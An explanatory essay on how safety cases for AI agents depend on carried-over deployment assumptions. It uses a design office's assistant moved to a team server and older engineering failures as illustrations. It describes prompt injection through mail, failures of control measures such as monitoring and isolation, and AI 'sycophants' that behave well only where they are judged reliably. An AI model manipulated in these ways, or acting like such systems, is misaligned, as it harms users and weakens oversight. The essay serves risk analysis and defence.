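# Why safety arguments for AI agents may fail when the deployment setting changes

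## Agents, safety arguments and deployment settings

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, but once a developer connects it to programs that run commands, send messages or call other services, its output can change a file, a calendar or a bank balance. Before people let an agent do such things, someone usually has to argue that it is safe enough. That argument depends on facts about both the agent and the setting where it runs, and the setting often changes. For example, a company may install an agent for its staff that a developer built for personal use, or a laboratory may test an agent on a closed network and then connect it to live systems. Facts about the first setting may not hold in the second.

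### Why an agent's surroundings are part of its safety

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of actions at its own discretion. Some systems combine several agents, and some run with little or no human oversight. The request covers only systems whose actions can make lasting changes outside the agent itself, and excludes ordinary chatbots.

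Suppose a model produces the command to delete a folder. In a chat window, the command is text and does no harm unless a person runs it. An agent with access to the command line runs it and deletes the folder. How bad that is depends on facts outside the model, such as which folder it was, whose work was in it and whether a backup exists.

An agent's surroundings can also influence it, because it reads mail, web pages and files that strangers may have written. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent reads as an instruction although its user did not give it. An agent that sorts incoming mail may therefore follow instructions from anyone who knows the address. It acts with delegated authority, meaning the permissions and credentials it holds on someone's behalf. The same model can do little damage with a bad instruction if it can only read a public calendar, but a great deal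 if it has a company's passwords.

NIST asked how security threats vary with an agent's tools, whether it is deployed internally or externally, and whether it is hosted on an organisation's own premises or in the cloud. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. The responses are opinions from people who chose to answer, not measurements, but they suggest that practitioners see agents as an extension of a familiar problem.

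### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case is a safety argument written out in full for review, with its claims, evidence and assumptions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator may now have to approve a safety case before granting a licence. Critics object that a safety case can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well the method works.

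*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised set of reasons for thinking that serious harm is unlikely once a system has been "deployed to a particular setting". In Buhl and colleagues' definition, the claim is that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Both definitions make the setting part of the claim. Shortening "safe enough for this use, in this place" to "safe" therefore makes the claim much broader, and the original evidence may be far too little to support it.

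The deployment setting is everything around the agent that affects its safety: who can access it, where it runs, who runs it, and what it can access or change. Clymer and colleagues describe it as the environment that a system interacts with, which may include users, online services and physical infrastructure. Buhl and colleagues list who can access a model, and how, among the setting's key elements. The boundary between system and setting is partly a matter of convention. Clymer and colleagues, for example, treat the people who review flagged outputs as part of the system. An agent moved to a new setting may no longer have those reviewers, whichever side of the boundary they are on.

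Clymer and colleagues include a separate step for the deployment setting in their procedure for building a safety case. They call it justifying the deployment assumptions, which are the claims that do not depend on how the AI behaves. Two of their examples are that outsiders will not steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and that companies with permission to train the model further will follow the terms of service. Testing the model cannot confirm either claim, so an auditor has to examine the security protecting the weights, or the companies themselves.

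Both papers are about catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so their risk thresholds don't apply to an assistant that might lose someone's mail. But the argument has the same structure in this smaller case, where it is easier to see.

### An assistant that moves from a laptop to a server

The head of a small design office installs an assistant agent on her laptop. It reads her mail, edits her files, runs commands and stores her passwords, as OpenClaw, a real personal assistant agent, can. She first tries it on a practice mailbox that cannot send anything out. It does well, so she connects it to her real accounts, where it continues to do well. She would say that it has done nothing harmful and is safe enough for her, which is reasonable given the evidence she has.

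Her colleagues then want the agent too, so the office copies it to a server for the whole team, with the same code, model, tools and stored passwords. Several unwritten assumptions that were true on the laptop are no longer true on the server.

| True on the laptop | What the argument used it for | On the team's server |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner gave the agent instructions | Every instruction came from someone entitled to everything the agent could open | Every colleague gives it instructions |
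| Requests came from programs on the same machine | The agent could do without a password | Requests arrive over a network |
| The files and accounts were the owner's own | A mistake would mostly hurt the person who had accepted the risk | One person's request can expose another person's files |
| The owner installed and configured the agent | The person in charge of the settings had every reason to get them right | An administrator or a hosting company is in charge |
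| The owner was usually at the screen | She could notice an odd action and stop it | The agent runs overnight with nobody watching |
| The first trial used a practice mailbox | An error in the trial could hurt nobody | Errors reach clients |

The owner never decided that the agent should have one user. It had one because the laptop did, and there was no reason to mention it. Each row is a possible carried-over assumption, a condition that held in the first setting and that the argument still relies on in the second, where nobody has checked it. The last row also records an assumption the owner had carried over earlier, when she connected the agent to her real mailbox based on a trial in a practice one.

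### Who is asking, and from where

In security engineering, a trust boundary is the line inside which people and programs are allowed to act without further checks on one another. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, applies the idea to data, which a program treats as untrusted on one side of the line and assumes to be trustworthy on the other. In a survey quoted in the forum post *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, 64% of respondents instead defined it as a grouping of things that share the same level of trust. The move from the laptop to the server expands the boundary from one person and one machine to the whole team, unless someone draws new lines inside it.

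The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the agent. On the laptop the operator and the user were the same person. If the office rents space for its agent from a hosting company, the office becomes a tenant, one of several customers whose data and agents share a platform. The office does not know the other tenants.

NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access. Authorization determines what that party may do; NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity defines authorizing as deciding to grant access. The office could add a password to its server and still have only authentication, if everyone who logs in can have the agent open every file.

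The loopback address (127.0.0.1, or "localhost") is the network address that programs on one machine use to reach each other. Since traffic to it does not leave the machine, a developer may treat any request from it as the owner's. A reverse proxy is a server that receives outside requests and passes them to a program behind it. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent, requests from the internet can arrive from the loopback address and look local.

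Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. These servers run either on the user's machine or remotely over the network. According to the protocol's documentation, a local server typically serves a single client, the component that connects an AI application to the server, while a remote server typically serves many clients.

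Like the assistant, the protocol has moved to a new deployment setting. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, recounts that the protocol's designers had in mind one AI application talking to a program on the same machine, and that many early servers ran locally with no authorization. Developers now run such servers remotely for many tenants. The July 2026 version of the protocol tightens authorization and starts to retire a feature called roots, which let an application list the folders a server could work in. According to Jaiswal, the feature relied on assumptions about file systems that do not hold on remote or cloud machines. Security was only part of the motive for the new version, since its main change makes it easier to spread traffic over many machines.

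According to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Download counts don't measure deployments, but a habit formed when the protocol ran locally could by now have reached a great many systems. In SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026), analysts at the internet company Akamai judge that the new version removes some weaknesses but leaves more security decisions to the people who build and run the servers.

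### Four assumptions

The table comes down largely to four assumptions, all of them common well beyond this one office:

- There is one user. Everyone who can give the agent instructions is entitled to everything it can do.
- The network is local. A request from a nearby address comes from someone entitled to make it.
- The operator is trusted. Whoever installs the agent and holds its credentials is competent, and acts in the interest of the people whose data it handles.
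- The test environment is sealed. Nothing the agent does in a test can reach a real system, and its behaviour there is a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

These assumptions can fail separately. If the owner had put the agent on a server that only she used, there would still be one user, but the network would no longer be local. Lending the laptop to a colleague would have added a second user but kept the network local. The fourth assumption can fail if the test environment leaks or if the agent behaves differently outside it. Clymer and colleagues count testing a system in a less secure environment as a deployment decision, so on their account such a move already calls for a safety argument.

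### What a move does to the argument

Moving an agent removes the support for the claim that it is safe until someone has checked the assumptions again, although the move does not show that the agent is unsafe. The owner's record of harmless use remains true, but the owner can no longer infer from it that the agent is safe on the server, because that inference depended on conditions such as "only I can give it instructions".

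Without a check, the safety argument made for the laptop can't show whether moving the agent to the server adds risk. The team might be three partners who already share one mailbox and every password, in which case the second and third users gain no new access. The agent could even end up safer than it was on the laptop if the office gives the server fresh accounts with little in them. But the stored passwords might also open the payroll.

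Some safety arguments depend very little on the deployment setting, so they would still hold if it changed. Clymer and colleagues describe inability arguments, which aim to show that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The design office can't use this kind of argument, because its agent is useful only if it can send mail and change files, and it could do either wrongly. The office's argument has to rest on who instructs the agent and the setting it runs in.

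Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. Under this assumption, whoever says the system is safe must produce the evidence, and deployment should wait until they do. This is consistent with the thesis, because treating a moved agent as unsafe until there is an argument for the new setting doesn't show that it is unsafe. Anyone who says that the assistant is dangerous on the server needs evidence for that too.

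Buhl and colleagues also want safety case writers to state which changes of context the case covers and which would require an updated one, and they give wider access as an example of such a change. The laptop's owner made no such list. If she had written down that only she could reach the agent, whoever copied it to the server could have checked whether that was still true.

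## How a safety argument depends on its setting

If the assistant's owner had set out her reasons as a safety engineer would, she would have stated "only I can reach it" separately. The writer of a safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test, and records the conditions under which the smaller claims together establish the broad one. An argument depends on its setting mainly through those conditions.

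### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases for AI follow a scheme called Claims Arguments Evidence. In this scheme, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the world, such as "the assistant won't send one client's files to another". Evidence is what people have observed, measured or judged, such as test results or expert opinion. An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the evidence or smaller claims that support it.

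*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the scheme to show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The template goes from claims at the top that are too vague to test down to specific ones at the bottom, for example that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks.

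Safety arguments mostly connect claims to evidence through two kinds of reasoning step, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, which is sound only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with a similar one that can. For example, instead of showing that "the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities", a developer might show that it fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. This substitution is reasonable if the tasks and test conditions are representative of the real world, a condition that Goemans and colleagues write beside the step as a "side-claim".

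The design office made the same kind of substitution without noticing. It wanted to know whether the assistant was safe on the team's server, but relied on the fact that it had been safe on the laptop. Its argument left out the side-claim that the laptop and the server are alike in every respect that affects safety.

### Context, assumptions and justifications

Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents the same kind of argument as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements. Goals are claims, strategies explain how smaller goals support a larger one, and solutions point to evidence. A context element defines terms or limits the scope of a claim. An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and a justification gives the author's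 reason for choosing a claim or a line of argument. A case for the assistant on the laptop might contain these entries:

| Element | Entry in the laptop's safety case |
|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant is safe enough for its owner's daily work |
| Context | One laptop, the owner's own accounts, the current model and tools |
| Strategy | Consider each way in which the assistant could do harm |
| Assumption | Only the owner gives the assistant instructions |
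| Justification | Risk per task is the measure because the owner can estimate it from a log |
| Solution | Results of the practice-mailbox trial; the log of daily use |

An author who marks a statement as an assumption admits that nothing in the diagram supports it. Someone has to check the assumption by other means, and check it again when the setting changes.

Under the standard, context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches them. The author doesn't have to repeat them lower down, which keeps a large diagram readable. But a reader who turns straight to the trial results will see the claims and evidence there but not the assumption that only the owner gives instructions.

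Even an explicitly stated context element can be ambiguous. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found three possible readings of a "control system definition" attached to a claim in a safety argument. It could be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, a way of identifying which system the argument is about, or a pointer to a document with more detail. A reviewer must check for truth only under the first reading. "One laptop" in the table has the same ambiguity. It may just name the machine, or it may be a premise that the agent runs nowhere else, which the copy on the server makes false. Graydon analysed definitions and examples, so his paper shows that such misreadings are possible but not how often they happen.

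### Defeaters

A defeater is a doubt or fact that, if it holds up, invalidates a step of a safety argument. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a stricter method of building such arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every reasoning step in the finished case to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. To meet this standard, the author usually has to add side-claims, and a reviewer can check each one for defeaters.

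*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater directly contradicts a claim, such as a log entry showing that the assistant mailed a file to the wrong client. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because part of the log is missing. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason to doubt that the claim follows from it. For example, the log may be complete and accurate but cover only one user, when a whole team uses the server. A change of setting often produces an undercutting defeater, which is easy to miss because rechecking the evidence reveals no fault in it.

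In a hypothetical example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it can take a dangerous model offline quickly and cites a successful test of its emergency protocol. The side-claim is that the test represents real conditions. The defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. The test still succeeded, but it is weaker support for the claim about a real emergency than it seemed.

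Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. Let *c* be the claim and *e* the evidence. The question is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

weight = (P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The weight is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Their example concerns a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether a result is correct. Engineers have validated the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of a system whose requirements have since changed a little. In the example, this validation has zero weight for the new version because it provides no evidence about how the oracle handles the changed requirements.

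Similarly, the owner's months of harmless use provide almost no evidence that the assistant handles her colleagues' requests safely, because she would have seen the same results even if it didn't. They still provide some evidence for claims that don't depend on who is asking, such as that the assistant files invoices in the right folder.

### Six steps, and the third in particular

Clymer and colleagues set out a procedure for building a whole safety case:

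1. Describe the system (models, other software and people) and the deployment decision, for example to give 1,000 trial users access through a chat console.
2. Turn "it won't cause a catastrophe" into a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the deployment assumptions.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one agent and the programs that monitor it.
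5. Estimate the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Estimate the risk from subsystems acting together.

The third step comes before any analysis of how the AI behaves, and the later steps assume its results are correct. For the assistant on the laptop, it would have covered claims such as "nobody else can send it requests" and "the machine holds nobody else's files". When the office copies the agent to the server, much of the description of the agent in the first and fourth steps still applies, but the third step has to be redone almost from scratch. A reviewer with limited time to assess the move should therefore focus on that step.

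Some conditions belong to more than one step of the procedure. For example, how often an agent obeys a malicious message depends partly on the model and partly on who writes the messages, so it belongs to both the third and fifth steps. A team that treats it purely as a property of the model will test it once and reuse the result when the setting changes.

Some safety engineers think this approach starts too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy, whereas in older industries the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. The assistant's developer, for example, left out a password because the agent would have one user on one machine, long before anyone thought of a server. A case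 begun at the design stage could have recorded that reason while someone still remembered it.

### What one false assumption does

The argument has a simple logical form. Let E be the evidence, A₁ to Aₙ the assumptions, R the risk and r the highest risk that the people responsible will accept. Then:

E and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ together support R ≤ r

If assumption A₂ is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, even though every test result in the evidence E remains true. More evidence of the same kind doesn't repair the argument, because the new results would also depend on A₂ to connect them to the conclusion. A₂ being false also doesn't imply that R is greater than r.

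Moving an agent to a new setting often makes an assumption doubtful rather than clearly false. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95. If a change of setting left reviewers only 50% confident in one component, with the other six unchanged, their confidence in the overall claim would fall to about 48%. Even if they became certain of the other six, it could not rise above 50%.

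That calculation treats the components as independent. Barrett and colleagues note that a case might do better if several different lines of argument supported the same claim. In an interview study they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners who write safety cases had a negative view of numerical confidence methods, and one had a positive view. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which assumption matters most than for deciding whether a system is safe.

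### The assistant in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the assistant does harm on a given task only if three things happen: a harmful instruction arrives, the agent follows it, and the agent has the authority to do the damage. Then:

risk per task = chance that a harmful instruction arrives × chance that the agent follows it × chance that it has the authority to do harm

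The second probability applies to cases where an instruction has arrived, and the third to cases where the agent has followed it. A "harmful instruction" can be given in good faith, as when a colleague makes a request that would expose someone else's files.

| Setting | Instruction arrives | Agent follows it | Agent has the authority | Risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.00005 |
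| Team server | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Team server, after senders adapt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| The same, with few permissions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The risk is 1 in 20,000 tasks on the laptop and 1 in 200 on the server. It is a hundred times higher on the server because the agent now reads a shared inbox and takes requests from the whole team. If the office had accepted a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, the laptop's risk would be half the limit and the server's would be fifty times the limit.

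A test of the model measures only the second factor. For example, testers might send the agent 1,000 harmful instructions and find that it follows 50. The model will get the same score on this test wherever it runs, so it will still be true that the agent passed its safety test. The hundredfold increase comes entirely from a factor the test didn't measure.

The third row of the table covers the possibility that 0.05 is itself too low. Testers found that figure with a particular set of messages. Clymer and colleagues call systems "pushovers" if they behave well when people put little effort into manipulating them and badly when people put in a lot. They point out that users may collectively put in far more effort than the evaluators did. Few people had a reason to try to manipulate the agent on the laptop. The server holds client files and perhaps the payroll, so more people have more reason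 to try, and someone whose first message fails can write a different one. The chance that the agent follows a harmful instruction therefore depends on the senders as well as the agent. If it rises to 0.2, the risk is four hundred times what it was on the laptop.

Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed even if the sender never improves the wording. If each of a sender's 20 attempts has an independent 0.05 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Clymer and colleagues discuss a similar formula for large numbers of AI subsystems and consider it naive, partly because developers who notice a failed attempt will respond to it. The laptop's owner, sitting at her screen, might have noticed a failed attempt, but nobody is watching the server overnight.

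The last row shows that the office can also lower the risk by changing the setting, without changing the model. If it gives the server fresh accounts that could do damage in only 1 case in 100, the risk falls to 1 in 5,000, even with senders who have adapted. That is a hundredth of the risk in the row above, but still twice the office's limit.

The formula leaves out how bad the harm would be and how many tasks the agent performs. A team will probably give the agent more tasks than one person did, so the number of harmful events per month would grow by a larger factor than the risk per task.

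### How assumptions get lost

When an agent moves to a new setting, the assumptions that cause trouble are usually the ones people no longer notice, because no one thinks to check them before the move. An assumption can go unnoticed in at least four ways.

Some assumptions seem too obvious to write down, such as the laptop having a single user. Even specialists leave such gaps. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues because it gives evidence for one of its claims, that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument linking the evidence to the claim. When Barrett and colleagues filled in that argument, they included a sub-claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That figure was the total duration of three activities, and it was correct only if each began as soon as the previous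 one ended. They stated this condition as a side-claim, where a reviewer could question it.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the steps of a safety argument to be deductive, which exposes many such conditions. But this requirement can't expose a condition that nobody on the team can imagine failing. Software that monitors a running system and prompts people to update its safety case has a similar limit. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defeater Cards* that someone has to specify the triggers in advance.

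Other assumptions are written down, but not where the next deployer looks. The assistant's developer may have mentioned the single-user assumption in a design note, while the administrator who sets up the server reads only the installation guide. Staff also leave without passing on their reasoning. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, often without the context a later reviewer would need. They propose a standard card for each defeater that states, among other things, where it applies and what should prompt a new review. They tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested them with users, so it is an open question whether busy deployers would read them. Engineers who build reusable software parts have a similar habit of listing each part's "assumptions of use".

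A deployer may also read the assumption and break it anyway, because no code enforces it. For example, the manual might say that the assistant is for a single user, while the program accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. The manual doesn't prevent other people from using the assistant, so the assumption holds only as long as people follow the manual. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may need to explain how the developer will prevent uses outside its scope.

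The model can change in the same way. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without the application owner's control. The office's safety case could name the exact version the office tested, and the agent could still be running on a different one the following week. A program that blocked startup with an unfamiliar model or a second user would make the safety case's assumptions more likely to hold.

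Finally, a safety argument can fail when someone quotes its conclusion without its conditions. The main claim in the template by Goemans and colleagues is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The claim doesn't specify a setting, but they explain that a real safety case should, including whether users reach the model through the developer's servers or can download it. Suppose a developer's case for a model on its own servers relies on being able to take the model offline within seven days. Someone who quotes only the main claim might use it to support publishing the weights. But the developer's case would no longer hold, because, as Goemans and colleagues note, a developer can't effectively take an openly released system offline when other people can copy it and pass it on.

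Barrett and colleagues expect that executives with limited technical background will often decide whether to deploy a system, and they recommend showing these executives the level of confidence in pictures rather than text. This summary needs to include the deployment setting, since it may be the only part of the safety case they see.

### Four kinds of argument

How much a change of setting matters also depends on why people think a system is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort these reasons into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

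| Kind of argument | Claim about the AI system | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not do the harm in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | It could not do the harm given the measures around it | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could do the harm but would not | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | The head of the security service says so |

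Control arguments depend most explicitly on the setting, because they rest on measures such as monitoring an agent's actions or isolating it from other systems. If those measures are missing or stop working, the argument fails, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. The model's weights must also be secure, since a thief could run the model without any of the measures. Listing the measures helps the next deployer see what must be in place before the argument can apply.

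A trustworthiness argument relies on evidence of honesty from particular circumstances, and that evidence has to extend to new ones, even though the argument may seem easier to apply elsewhere because we expect an honest person to be honest anywhere. Clymer and colleagues call a systematic difference between the test environment and the deployment environment a distribution shift. Pushovers are only one of the types of system that such a shift can expose. "Sycophants" aim for good ratings rather than honesty, so they behave well where people can judge their work reliably and badly where people can't. "Drifters" gradually change their behaviour when they run for longer than the tests did. A system may also fail on a rare input that never came up in testing. The strength of a trustworthiness argument therefore depends on experiments that measure how far behaviour carries over to new settings.

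As a precaution, the office could widen the deployment in stages, adding one colleague at a time and reading the log before adding the next. Clymer and colleagues expect staged deployment to reveal isolated failures as they become more frequent. They don't expect it to warn of failures that happen together, for example if a system and the programs that monitor it all break down under the same conditions.

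Deference passes the problem to AI advisers. They must judge safety at least as well as the people who would otherwise decide, and they must be trustworthy, so the argument takes on the weaknesses of a trustworthiness argument. People would most want to defer on questions too hard for them to check, but these may differ greatly from the questions they used to test the advisers. One of the main arguments for trusting advisers requires that no such extreme shift occurs. An adviser also needs to know about the setting, because approval of the assistant based on a description of the laptop doesn't cover its use on the server.

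### Does inability hold everywhere?

Inability arguments can also fail, because AI systems change after people have tested them. An infant can't steal the diamond from a museum or from a kitchen table, but infants grow up. Clymer and colleagues say the argument needs a premise that the system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it. They discuss several ways it could fail. Developers may connect the model to better scaffolding software, and testers are unlikely to have found the best scaffolding for every task. People with access to the weights may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. A system that keeps learning in use may pick up abilities from the experts who talk to it.

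Safety arguments usually allow for later improvements by including a margin of safety. If a system fails even much easier versions of the dangerous tasks, modest improvements shouldn't make it dangerous. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose assumptions include a buffer for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with more than 10% of the computing power used to pre-train the model. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The sketch is an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues don't vouch for its figures, but it shows that "any realistic setting" means any setting the writers thought realistic at the time, with an allowance for some progress.

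A weak AI system can be so far from able to cause a catastrophe that the argument for its safety depends very little on where it runs. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, an early language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though they find it hard to rule out that later modifications could make a difference. The safety margin shrinks as systems improve, and they expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would have some of the dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues likewise doubt that inability arguments, which claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, can remain the main support for safety cases in the long run.

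For an agent the change can be much more sudden, because its tools partly determine what it can do. An assistant that can only read a public calendar can't leak the payroll. That argument holds whether the assistant runs on a laptop or a server, but it fails once someone gives the assistant access to the payroll and a tool for sending mail. The office then needs a control or trustworthiness argument, even though the model and its scores on every test of the model alone are the same.

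## What safety engineers learned from reused software

Long before AI agents, engineers reused software in new machines and relied on its record in the old ones. There are detailed accounts of three such cases, involving a radiation machine, a rocket and an operating system. The software was far simpler than a language model, and experts could read it line by line, but they still missed that some of the conditions it depended on no longer held.

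### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both added a computer to older designs that had worked without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, but they kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop a machine from running in a dangerous state. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam and could prevent it from turning on.

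From the start, AECL designed the Therac-25 to rely on a computer. One programmer developed its software from the Therac-6 software, and it also included Therac-20 routines for electron treatment. AECL chose not to duplicate all the earlier machines' interlocks and relied on software for more of the machine's safety.

In 1983 AECL analysed the new machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a possible accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion but did not justify the figure.

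In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the entry and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the centre's documentation did not explain, and she pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. A second patient died after the same malfunction occurred there in April. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it depended on editing the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

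Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the fault in a Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students started using it. Borger found that the same programming error caused this when students edited the prescription in certain ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error had only been a nuisance.

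The Therac-20's harmless record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but AECL reused the software without some of the interlocks. Leveson and Turner write that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. They link the shared error only to the two Tyler accidents and warn against blaming any of the accidents on a single cause. Poor software engineering and AECL's slow response to reports also contributed.

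### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one backup.

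Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and produced nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown was held late, engineers would not have to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need this feature. The project kept it anyway, and the Board presumed this was because changing software that worked well seemed unwise.

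The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It held this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for very large values.
2. The software converted the value to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 combinations, so this format can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.
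3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, the value no longer fitted.
4. The conversion caused an error, and the code had no protection against it. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so the backup unit shut down.
5. The active unit ran the same software and failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It sent out diagnostic data in place of flight data.
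6. The main computer treated the diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, began to break up under aerodynamic forces and destroyed itself.

Engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, one of the three, that judgment was correct on Ariane 4.

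The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no explanation for leaving the variables unprotected, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find the assumption behind that decision among so many documents.

Tests could also have revealed the problem. The project had planned to use the real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified on their own. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this decision but saw a "definite risk" in treating separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, as validation for the new rocket.

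A second assumption, that a backup unit would protect against the failure of the first, proved wrong in the same second of flight. The Ariane programme was used to planning for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. A backup gives little protection against a design error if it contains the same error.

### Windows NT's C2 rating

In July 1995 the US National Security Agency gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 operating system a security rating called C2. A C2 system has to identify each user, let file owners decide who can open their files, and keep a record of what users do. The rating mattered commercially because Defense Department rules called for rated products in many systems, although they allowed exceptions.

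Microsoft (1998) says in its security guide for Windows NT that the rating covers "stand-alone" machines of three named models. Lee and Schell (1996), in *Network Security*, quote the government's list of evaluated products, which says the evaluated configuration "does not include a network environment". They were writing for Novell, a competitor, but Microsoft officials confirmed that networking was excluded in Route Fifty's *NT critic gets audience with DOD chieftains* (1998). The Compaq computers in the evaluation also had their floppy drives disabled. This mattered because someone who started a PC from a floppy disk could get at its files without Windows NT running.

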